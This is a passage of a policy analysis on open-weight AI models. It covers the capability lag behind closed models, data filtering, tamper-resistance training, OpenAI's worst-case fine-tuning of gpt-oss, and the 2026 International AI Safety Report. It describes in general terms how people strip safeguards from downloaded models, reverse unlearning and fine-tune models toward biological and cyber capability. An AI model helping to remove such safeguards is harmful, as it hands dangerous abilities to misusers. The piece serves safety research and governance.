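The lag matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added protections earlier in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help someone make a biological weapon. If open-weight models become equally capable within a year, anyone will be able to download the same ability without most of those protections. The Key Update does not state this conclusion explicitly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Bengio wrote with two other members of the Key Update's team and many others, does, and warns that open-weight models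 could soon cross critical capability thresholds.

The lag also determines how much warning governments get under a plan like the NTIA's, which uses closed models to predict what open models will soon be able to do.

### R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss

The Key Update's section on open-weight models names models only in its notes, which list several released in 2025. Three of them show how varied the releases were.

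On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out its working before it answers. Until then, outsiders had mostly had to study leading reasoning models through a company's interface. They could examine R1 directly, and it was close to the best.

Alibaba released the Qwen3 family of models in April 2025. The smallest has 0.6 billion weights and the largest has 235 billion. The largest uses only 22 billion at a time, so it costs less to run than its size suggests. Alibaba published an improved version of it in July. In September, Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, which is about four times as large, but did not release its weights.

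OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, two days before it launched the closed GPT-5. By that autumn, people were downloading the larger version from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI and Alibaba both sell closed models and give away open ones, so the groups of open and closed developers overlap.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. The table uses the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

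| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, version of May 2025 | 142.2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (142.0) |
| Qwen3, largest version, July 2025 | 145.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 (146.7) |
| gpt-oss, larger version, August 2025 | 140.8 | o3-mini, January 2025 (141.6) |

Each score could easily be off by several points, but gpt-oss does not seem to have been the best open model when it was released, although it came from the best-known company. In October 2025, Epoch had expected gpt-oss to turn out better than R1.

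Epoch also estimates that training each of the three models took 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a fifteenth of its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative. If the estimates are roughly right, a developer can stay within months of the leaders with a much smaller final training run, and high training costs will not keep the number of capable open models low.

### How one release can have three different gaps

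The capability gap between open and closed models, measured in time, depends on when one starts and stops counting.

Suppose a closed model scores 140 on 1 January, and a better one scores 150 on 1 May. An open model scores 140 on 1 July, and the next improvement in open models comes on 1 November.

| Way of counting | Gap |
|---|---|
| From the day a closed model first scored 140 until an open model did | 6 months |
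| From the day closed models moved beyond 140 until the open model's release | 2 months |
| From the day closed models moved beyond 140, averaged over every day from July to November | 4 months |

All three are reasonable. The first describes how long an ability takes to become public. The last describes how out of date the best open model is on a typical day, including the months between releases.

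Published figures differ in which of these methods they use. In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long after closed models open models reached each score, then averaged those delays. In May 2026 it measured the gap day by day, as in the last row. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb (2026), uses the first row's method but a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time was still nine points ahead. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind and still be clearly weaker than the leader.

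The measured gap also depends on how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Because scores contain noise, Epoch counts a model as level if the difference is not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 points and GPT-4 scored 126, which Epoch treats as a tie, reached after about 14 months. For its 2026 figures, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. This rule is generous, and when Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average gap grew from four months to six.

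The measured gap also depends on the test. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have never seen, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a small spatial reasoning test that uses 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Tests of cyberattack skills give a different figure.

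### Did the gap narrow?

| Source | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's report of 2024 | Up to 2024 | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Not stated | Less than a year |
| Epoch, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |

Most of the table's fall from "about a year" to "about three months" is probably due to a change of measure. The second row includes nearly two years that the first row also covers. In 2024 Ben Cottier, Epoch's lead researcher on the report, put the lag of the best open model at about one year, and TIME gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which took some 16 months to match the first GPT-4. On Epoch's later index, the same Llama model was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI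 released o1-mini in September 2024. The same measure could not have put the gap at both a year and zero at about the same time.

Some of the narrowing may be real, since GPT-4 kept its lead for more than a year by either method, and no later closed model in Epoch's figures seems to have kept one for as long. The rise from 3.5 to four months is weaker evidence of a change. Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger, but it had changed its averaging method, and four months is well inside the interval for the earlier estimate.

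Bengio's team also writes that the gap "has shortened over time", citing Epoch's 2024 report and Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. The first came out before R1 and the second before gpt-oss, so neither could cover all the open-weight releases that set 2025 apart. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* draws on the same two works and puts the lag at 6 to 12 months. The Key Update does not cite Epoch's three-month figure, which had appeared less than four weeks earlier.

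The estimate of "less than a year" was cautious, and it has held up. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are useful checks because they were two of the models whose biological abilities had worried their developers. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed GPT-5's score on Epoch's index in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. The July 2025 version of Qwen3, also an open model, scored higher than Opus 4 just two months after Opus 4 came out.

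The index measures general ability, so it does not show that Qwen3 knew as much about pathogens. Nobody should use it to decide whether a model could help with a weapon. For that, officials would need to track the gap on tests of the particular danger.

Another reason to think the true gap is longer than Epoch's figures is that companies do not always release their best closed models, and Epoch can only score models with enough public test results. This is partly good news for governments. If a company lets officials test a model months before its release, or a model it never releases, they get more warning than the public figures suggest.

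### Filtering the training data

A shorter gap makes it more urgent to find safeguards that survive a download, which means safeguards built into the weights.

The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as some developers of biological AI tools have done. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they process an enormous collection of text. Before pretraining, the developer uses software to remove documents on subjects such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Anyone who later wants the model to help with one of those subjects has to teach the model that subject from the beginning.

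The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested filtering of biological material. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, their models resisted thousands of steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training meant to restore the missing ability. For safeguards added after pretraining, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. This comparison is the basis for the claim that filtering is about ten times as durable.

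The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. Their inventors also reported resistance to thousands of rounds or more, and the figure fell to several hundred only after other people attacked them. Filtering may also lose some of its advantage when outsiders test it. Casper also helped write the Key Update, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists him and O'Brien as its first two authors, so the favourable view of filtering in all three works is not fully independent. Still, there is good reason to expect a real advantage, because teaching a model a subject should take more work than uncovering knowledge it already has.

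Filtering takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used a quick first check followed by a closer one, and together these took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. The bigger drawback is lost knowledge, since their filter also removed many harmless documents. This is hard to avoid, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly removes 1 percent of the rest. It misses 5,000 dangerous documents and discards about 10 million harmless ones, or roughly 105 for each dangerous one it catches. Many of the harmless ones will be on related subjects, such as ordinary virology, which doctors and vaccine researchers need.

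How well filtering works depends on the subject. It works best on a whole field of specialised knowledge, where a model needs many facts to be useful. It does little against offensive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere, and it seems to fail for very narrow scientific topics. Bengio's team points out that in computer security, strong coding skills are useful to both customers and attackers, so a developer can hardly filter out one use and keep the other.

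In at least one prominent case, gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering and found it ineffective. It is hard to say why the results differ, because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how much effort they put into filtering. The Key Update cites OpenAI's paper as a source on filtering but does not mention this result.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats quite well when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many people now connect models to web search, which could supply such documents automatically. The developer of a downloaded model cannot monitor for this, as a company hosting a model can. Nobody seems to have tested whether a filtered model with web search is as useful as a model trained on the missing material. Filtering might still make a difference,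 because human experts are much better than beginners at finding answers in their own field.

### Training for tamper resistance

Other methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Besides unlearning, which the Interim Report had already found unreliable, they include training for tamper resistance. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attack during training. Let w be the weights that the developer will release and w′ the weights after the simulated attack. Training then looks for weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

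error on useful tasks with w − λ × error on harmful tasks with w′

The first term keeps the model useful. Because of the minus sign, the second term rewards the model for remaining bad at harmful tasks even after someone has tampered with it. The developer chooses λ, and a high value makes the model more resistant to tampering but usually less capable at useful tasks.

The results have been disappointing. Bengio's team reports that people can reverse unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. The best methods withstand several hundred training steps by outside testers. Both are small amounts of training by professional standards, though the figures are not directly comparable, because one step may use a single example or a large batch, and researchers have no standard unit for the effort of an attack.

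A developer can simulate only some kinds of attack, and a model that resists those may fail against others. The methods that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and writing quality. A developer that used them would give its users a worse product, and those users could switch to a competitor's for free.

Some researchers have proposed training models on false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who gets past the model's refusals receives instructions that don't work. So far, the false information does not reliably carry over to the model's answers to related questions, and the training can interfere with what the model has learned about other subjects.

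It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material might be the larger obstacle, but nobody has established how large it is. The paper concludes that any safeguard will fail after enough further training on enough data, and that practical methods can only make harmful changes burdensome. That burden would still deter some people, at least until somebody shared a modified copy.

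### Testing the worst case: gpt-oss

Safeguards built into the weights may fail, but a developer can at least find out what the model would do without them. Developers usually test a model before release by asking it harmful questions and counting the refusals. This is a poor measure of the danger of an open-weight model, because a determined attacker will remove the safeguards before using it. In a worst-case test, the developer privately removes them first and measures what the model can then do.

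OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For computer security, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose to find hidden text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

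*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards. A developer has a fair case for publishing a model that stays below that level even after the developer has tried to push it over.

The test is more informative than a count of refusals, and OpenAI's researchers were probably better equipped than nearly all the people who might misuse the model. But their failure to make gpt-oss more dangerous does not show that nobody could. Attackers can keep trying for as long as they like, and in 2027 they will have better tools and training data than OpenAI had in the summer of 2025. OpenAI cannot recall the model if one of them succeeds.

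A comparison with o3 also does not measure marginal risk, because people could use o3 only with its safeguards on. The fairer comparison is with the open models already available. R1 and Qwen3 had both scored slightly higher than gpt-oss on Epoch's index, so gpt-oss added little in general ability, though that does not establish the same for biology.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method before the release. One of them was METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and to the group that advises the company on safety. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added to the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data the company could obtain.

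The limit is understandable for a company about to launch a product, but it rules out some of the most useful evidence. No reviewer could have asked for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study of novices by Hong and colleagues. A reviewer who thought the tests in general could not support a decision to publish would also have had no obvious place to say so. METR's involvement therefore makes the results more credible, but it does not amount to independent approval of the release.

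Unlike filtering and tamper resistance, such a test does not make the model less useful, though the developer must spend some money and time on it. It protects people only if the developer is prepared to withhold or weaken the model after a bad result.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

Bengio's team calls the technical safeguards for open-weight models "immature". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes 16 open problems. It also surveys what developers reported about safeguards for the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. The table gives the number of families whose developers mentioned each type of safeguard at all.

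| Type of safeguard | Families, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to identify and trace copies | 0 |

The six include Qwen3, whose report has a few sentences on the subject, while DeepSeek's report on R1 doesn't mention it. Developers may do more than they report. Several of the six also describe steps taken late in training, which are less likely to last than filtering at the start. Among developers of the image and video models that people often use for deepfakes, only two mentioned safe data.

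The last two rows concern the period around and after release. A developer that releases a model in stages can see how people misuse it while there is still time to change course. In one technical version of this, users run most of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its own server. The two parts must exchange data for every piece of text, which slows the model down. Researchers also do not know how large the withheld part must be to stop people from reconstructing it. Developers could instead publish the weights in encrypted form, but current techniques can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the larger gpt-oss.

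Tracing means working out which model somebody used to cause harm. Developers can hide an identifying pattern in the weights, but ordinary changes such as compressing the model can make the pattern unreadable. Researchers can also compare two models to see whether one was derived from the other. This works reasonably well for a single pair but badly for a whole website, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Two thousand models make about 2 million pairs, and people may upload thousands of new models to Hugging Face in a day.

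Testing has the same problem of scale. Researchers have mostly studied one kind of tampering, further training, and a defence that works against one kind often fails against another. No standard set of tests covers them all, so a developer can publish truthful results that include only the attacks its model resists.

Better methods may not be enough, because companies have little reason to pay for them. A developer that filters its training data pays for the work and gets a model that lacks some useful knowledge, while most of the people this protects will never use the model.

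## February 2026: how the second report changed the account

The 2026 Report came out on 3 February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues devote the six-page section 3.4 to open-weight models. Much of the section repeats the 2025 chapter in fewer words. The biggest changes are that they moved the subject to the chapter on risk management, cut a long paragraph on competition, and added a sentence about what developers should not do.

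| Subject | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the report | Chapter on risks | Chapter on risk management |
| Levels of access | Seven | The same seven, with newer examples |
| Benefits | Research, adaptation, scrutiny, less reliance on a few companies | The first three, plus control over private data and a part for poorer regions in developing AI |
| Main gap in the evidence | Effect on competition | Whether safeguards against misuse work in practice |
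| Flaws passed on to later products | A separate risk, with bias as an example | Part of the passage on irreversibility, without bias |
| Rules that cannot work | Permanent watermarks, limits on fine-tuning | No discussion |
| Advice | Six points for governments | One paragraph, partly about developers |
| Escaped closed models | Two sentences on leaks | A separate box on theft |

### A new place in the report

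The 2025 chapter came at the end of the part on risks, while the new section sits between one on technical safeguards and one on how societies can withstand harm. The new placement is sensible because open weights affect which protections still work against harms such as fraud and poisoning, rather than being a harm of the same kind. But a chapter on risk management is mostly about closing gaps, so open release appears there mostly as a gap. The one exception is in section 3.1, which lists recent open-weight releases among the developments that have made risk management slightly easier, because more researchers can now study highly capable models.

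The executive summary changed in the same direction. In the 2025 summary, Bengio wrote that open weights help safety research, increase transparency and make flaws easier to find. The new summary mentions "research and commercial benefits", particularly for people with fewer resources, and then lists the drawbacks. Its paragraph on open weights no longer mentions safety research, transparency or marginal risk. An official who reads only the summary will learn less than they would have from the 2025 version about why someone concerned with safety might favour open release.

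### Small changes of wording

The body of section 3.4 is fairer to open models than the summary. The 2025 paragraph on benefits cited two works, both about the cost of training, while the new passage cites a dozen. The writers add that people who run a model on their own devices can keep sensitive data to themselves. They also call open weights critical for letting most of the world's population take part in developing AI. They are more careful than before about the benefits of scrutiny, writing that having more people examine a model makes it more likely that someone will find its flaws, "though this is not guaranteed".

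The 2025 Report recorded a disagreement about which parts of a model must be public for it to count as "open source". The 2026 Report says that most published models are more accurately called open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and data. This comes close to adopting the stricter of the two definitions.

The 2026 report gives more prominence to the irreversibility of open-weight release, which the 2025 report had already included in its executive summary and among its chapter's key points. The 2026 summary lists it first among the drawbacks, and section 3.4 gives it a heading of its own. The 2026 report also replaces the earlier example of a USB stick that can hold Llama 3.1 405B with an explanation that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can do little about it.

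The 2025 Report said that when websites such as Hugging Face take a model down, this is a "sufficient" barrier to many casual users who mean harm. The 2026 Report changed "sufficient" to "significant". The weaker word is probably better, because casual users can easily find models without safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations point out in their opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

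The second report treats the capability gap less carefully. In the text, the best closed models are "less than one year ahead", but in the caption of the chart beside it, the best open models lag "approximately one year". A gap of eleven months would fit both descriptions, but the difference affects the claim that the gap has narrowed since January 2025. Epoch AI, whose index the chart uses, had already estimated a lag of about one year in 2024, so the caption's figure would mean no narrowing. Neither the text nor the caption includes Epoch's much shorter estimate from October 2025.

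The examples offered as evidence that the gap narrowed are also not equally relevant. DeepSeek's R1 is relevant because it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Alibaba's Qwen was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, in August 2025, but that does not show how far it was behind the closed models.

### The missing paragraph on competition

The 2025 Report called the effect of open release on competition a key evidence gap and gave it one of the longest paragraphs in the chapter. Section 3.4 of the 2026 Report does not discuss this effect, and it also omits the earlier statement that open weights reduce reliance on a few large technology companies.

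The most likely explanation is the narrower scope. Bengio and colleagues focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and in doing so reduced the systemic risks from six to two, the labour market and human autonomy. Market concentration was one of the original six. However, they do not give this as the reason, and market concentration is not among the examples in their footnote of what only the earlier edition covered.

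The explanation also doesn't fit perfectly. The second report says it focuses on matters that remain particularly uncertain, and a year earlier the first report included among these the question of whether open-weight models loosen or tighten a few companies' hold on the most advanced AI. That question is also about the frontier.

Section 3.1 keeps part of the earlier concern, repeating the warning that one fault in a widely used model can spread to many sectors at once. Like the Interim Report, it does not address whether open-weight alternatives would reduce that danger or increase it by leaving old flaws in thousands of products.

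Two people associated with the report still seem to care about the subject. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that this edition reviews the "concentration of power", although the table of contents lists no such section. He also calls "responsible openness" of AI models essential. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on launch day, Bengio worried that people pay too little attention to how AI could create or preserve monopolies.

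A government considering limits on open release can find in section 3.4 of the report what it might lose in research, access and privacy. Because of the omission, it will have to go back to the 2025 Report to learn that the limits may or may not also strengthen the companies that sell closed models.

### Models "not capable enough to be dangerous"

Bengio and colleagues write that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits of publishing the weights may outweigh the additional risk, depending on how much risk the relevant decision-makers will tolerate.

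This concession is smaller than it appears. If a model is too weak to be dangerous, publishing it adds hardly any risk, so the benefits should outweigh the risk and the "may" is unnecessary. The statement is probably about models that could do some harm but nothing catastrophic.

The sentence leaves open what follows for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Readers will infer that the risks then outweigh the benefits. Some of the writers may believe that, but it would be hard to defend as a general rule. The writers observe later in the section that the same ability can be used in medicine and to cause harm, so the most dangerous models may also be among the most useful.

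The sentence also ties danger to capability, which does not fit some cases. The clearest evidence of harm from open release concerns image generators small enough to run on a phone. Conversely, a very capable model may add little danger if people can already download several equally capable ones. This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, which the report now presents as one approach among others. The report does not explain how a test based on capability relates to one based on added risk.

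The reference to risk tolerance seems to be a remnant of the 2025 Report's statement that "there is no single correct answer". The old wording was broader because it allowed for differences in governments' priorities in general, not only in how much risk they would accept.

### "Should not release"

Bengio and colleagues open Section 3.4 with an unsettled question: should some open-weight models face special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, because people can easily misuse them, or should they get special exemptions, for instance from rules that oblige companies to report to regulators? They do not answer it there, but near the end they address the part about requirements. "To avoid catastrophic harm", they write, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". They say developers should use the methods already established for closed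 models and add tests that account for later tampering.

This sentence is odd in a report that makes no specific policy recommendations and, in section 3.2, calls its own account of risk management descriptive.

There are ways to reconcile the two. The sentence is about what companies should do and proposes no law. It is also conditional on developers wanting to avoid a catastrophe. It does not settle whether they should release a model. A developer that tested its model, found serious risks and published the weights anyway would have complied with its literal wording. The 2025 chapter had used similar language ("must first") about setting a tolerable level of risk.

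Even so, "should not" is a recommendation in ordinary English. The report cites no source for it, so it is the report's own judgement, not a summary of other people's research. A government that wanted to make testing compulsory before open releases could quote the sentence with very little distortion. The report could have avoided this by saying that many researchers recommend such tests and citing those researchers.

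The judgement is rather modest, and people with different views of openness could accept it. The writing group included Elizabeth Seger and Sayash Kapoor, who had led the two papers behind the Interim Report's paragraph on open models, but the list of contributors does not show who wrote which section.

Many developers have not visibly met even this modest standard. OpenAI did test gpt-oss for tampering, and delayed its release in July 2025 to do more safety testing. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run some privately. Section 3.4 praises the performance of both companies' models but does not mention whether or how the companies tested them for danger.

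The second report acknowledges that evaluating risks may be difficult in practice because capabilities develop unpredictably, a release is permanent, and developers need evaluations to predict when a release would be harmful. The last of these is a reason to evaluate, not an obstacle. A more serious obstacle, noted in section 3.2, is that there is no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that its risk is acceptable, so developers are left to judge their own decisions.

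### What developers, auditors and websites can do

In addition to training-data filtering, Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of an open release, none of which requires a new law.

- **Outside audits.** A developer can give auditors full access to the model before release. The auditors can then do to it whatever an attacker might do later, while the developer can still change its mind.
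- **Staged release.** A developer can give the model to progressively larger groups before everyone has it.
- **Website rules.** Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites can write terms of service that let them remove models modified for harmful purposes.
- **Incident reports.** Companies that build applications on a model can set up ways to report harm and respond to it.

Staged release works less well for open weights than for a hosted model. A company that halts a hosted release can cut off the first users' access. If it has already sent them the weights, they still have the file and any of them can pass it on, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Staging works better if the developer lets early groups use the model on its own servers and releases the weights last.

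The rule for websites has a different weakness, because it depends on the purpose of a modification, which a website can't determine from the file alone. A blackmailer might want a version of gpt-oss that never refuses, but so might a novelist or a researcher who studies safeguards. The website could remove all such versions, which would also take them away from legitimate users, or remove only those whose makers advertise a harmful use.

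Some companies have already tied release to the results of their tests. In the report's table of safety frameworks, Meta's has three levels of risk. Meta would release a model at the moderate level with suitable precautions, withhold it at the high level and stop developing it at the critical level. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, mentions possible open source release only for the lowest of its four levels. The table covers twelve companies, not including DeepSeek or Alibaba.

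The second report now identifies the main evidence gap as whether technical measures against misuse work in the real world. It says that major developers are adopting such measures and gives gpt-oss as an example. This description is generous, since no developer in the survey of the ten most downloaded model families of 2025 had reported training for tamper resistance.

### Who answers for a modified model

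Section 3.4 ends by noting that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. It does not pursue the point, but section 3.1 explains why the law on AI harms is uncertain in general. Victims can already sue under ordinary law, but they may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies do not publish everything about how they manage risks. Responsibility is also divided among those who develop a model, build applications with it, offer it to the public and use it.

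Open weights lengthen this chain. Suppose a company publishes a model, and a hobbyist removes its refusals and uploads the new version. A small firm builds an image app on that version, and a customer uses the app to blackmail a classmate. The customer is clearly to blame but may have no money. The hobbyist may be anonymous, and the firm may not have understood what the hobbyist changed. The original developer is easy to find and probably rich, but it did not make the harmful version and cannot withdraw it.

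A lawyer for the victim could argue that the developer should have foreseen this. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. The developer could reply that toolmakers are not usually liable for every crime committed with an altered tool, and that under such a rule only companies able to afford the lawsuits would still release models openly. But if developers were never liable, they would have even less reason to pay for safeguards.

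One compromise would make liability depend on what the developer did before release. A developer that had tested the model after removing its safeguards and found little danger would be in a stronger position than one that had not run the test. The report does not propose this, but a court looking for a standard could use its sentence about testing.

The 2025 Report, by contrast, said that legal liability might deter users from breaking licence terms. User liability was the easier part of the problem, because the person who breaks the terms also does the harm.

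### Stolen weights

The last addition, Box 3.1, concerns models whose developers never intended to publish them. Bengio and colleagues argue that stolen weights would create risks similar to those of an open release, potentially without any of the mitigations. The best closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and a thief could remove their safeguards. A thief would also be free of the commercial, reputational and legal concerns that help make companies careful.

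Companies differ in how well they protect their weights. Some have promised to secure them against criminal gangs and their own employees, while others have made no public promise. Research cited in the box indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Companies could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing their buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

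The 2026 Report lists no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a spy who copied a model would not announce it, and the company might not notice or might prefer to keep quiet. The statement also doesn't cover leaks, and the 2025 Report mentioned that Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before its official release.

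The box weakens the contrast between open and closed models, since any comparison should allow for some probability that the closed model's weights will leak too. But theft and publication give the weights to different people. A government that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so the theft helps an attacker that already has money and experts. Publishing the weights helps people with few resources, and also lets researchers and defenders use the model. Theft has the same effect only if the thief puts the weights online.

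### How people responded

Few commentators on either side of the debate over open release seem to have examined section 3.4 closely, perhaps partly because of how the report was publicised. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, listed six highlights for the press, and none was about open weights. The seven key developments at the front of the report also leave them out, although section 3.4 describes a year of major releases.

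Most coverage repeated the main points without judging them. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reported that the weights cannot be recalled and that options for limiting harm after release may therefore be few. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was slightly inaccurate. It says that open-weight models are particularly susceptible to attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. Section 3.4 instead says that people who have the weights can change the model itself, so they do not need to trick it with hidden instructions.

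*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by the British think tank BISI, located its "open-source dilemma" in the second report's findings on biological AI tools, many of which are public tools with no safeguards. It expected these findings to dominate the policy debate in the near term. This reading is reasonable, and it shows a drawback of giving open weights their own section, because some of the most concrete evidence appears about seventy pages earlier.

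The "should not release" sentence doesn't specify which results should stop a release, but others were working on that question. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper from the same month, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how developers should publish advanced models. It proposed tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Özcan and colleagues likewise want stricter conditions for more advanced models, and suggest that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes. Models restricted in this way would no longer be open-weight under the definition used in the assessments.

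By the summer of 2026 the disagreement had become blunter. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, thought this overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Hugging Face and SaferAI had both reviewed drafts of the 2026 Report, though neither man was commenting on it. Papadatos nevertheless stated outright the conclusion that the Report had left implicit.

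## Evidence on cyberattacks, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can test a model's ability to hack more realistically than its ability to help make biological weapons, because they can build a network of computers, let the model attack it and record how far it gets. Criminals also attack real networks every day, so investigators have cases to study. The three main reports therefore have firmer evidence on cyberattacks than on biological weapons, but almost none of it concerns open-weight models.

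### What the three reports found

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes models that could break into a very insecure website on their own but failed at tasks that required many steps and some planning. Its cyber chapter cites no real attack. The closest evidence is in the chapter on fraud. In a sample of email accounts, new kinds of attack that trick people into giving up information rose by 135 percent between January and February 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and ChatGPT is a hosted model rather than an open-weight one.

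By January 2025, Bengio considered the risks "growing but currently limited". In tests based on a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, OpenAI's o1 detected 79 percent of the flaws in a set of programs. GPT-4o, released four months earlier, had detected 21 percent. A Google project used AI to find a previously unknown flaw that needed fixing in SQLite, a widely used database program. On another benchmark, however, models working without guidance could not solve any challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. State-sponsored hackers had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, study published flaws and correct their scripts, but no published system had broken into a real network by itself.

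A year later, Bengio and colleagues found "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. In November 2025 an AI developer had reported that an attacker used its models for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Models still lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. One system finished in the top 3 percent of a contest for high school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

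Bengio and colleagues also estimated how much AI had contributed to recent trends:

| Activity | Trend from 2024 to 2025 | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising; attacks on people's online identities up 32 percent in the first half of 2025 | Very likely |
| Influence operations | High throughout | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Rising; ransomware attacks on industrial organisations up 87 percent in a year | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
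| Development of new attacks | Rising | Some, but probably secondary to other causes |

Confidence is highest for deception, which is included only for comparison, and much lower for hacking itself. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

The Interim Report's cyber chapter does not mention open models. The 2025 chapter has one sentence on them, which refers readers to the chapter on open weights. The 2026 chapter also has one sentence, which says that attackers with capable open-weight models can move their use of AI "entirely offline and outside any oversight". Bengio and colleagues give no example of an attacker who did this.

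The lack of examples may be due more to the sources of evidence than to attackers' choice of models. Much of the evidence on real attacks comes from AI developers, who look for misuse among their own customers but cannot monitor copies of open-weight models that people run on their own hardware. The reports would therefore contain mostly closed-model cases even if attackers preferred open models.

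### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helps run the reports' secretariat, has tested open-weight models directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two of them with earlier closed models. The two are V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released that spring, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released.

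The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, the models attempted 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 require at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

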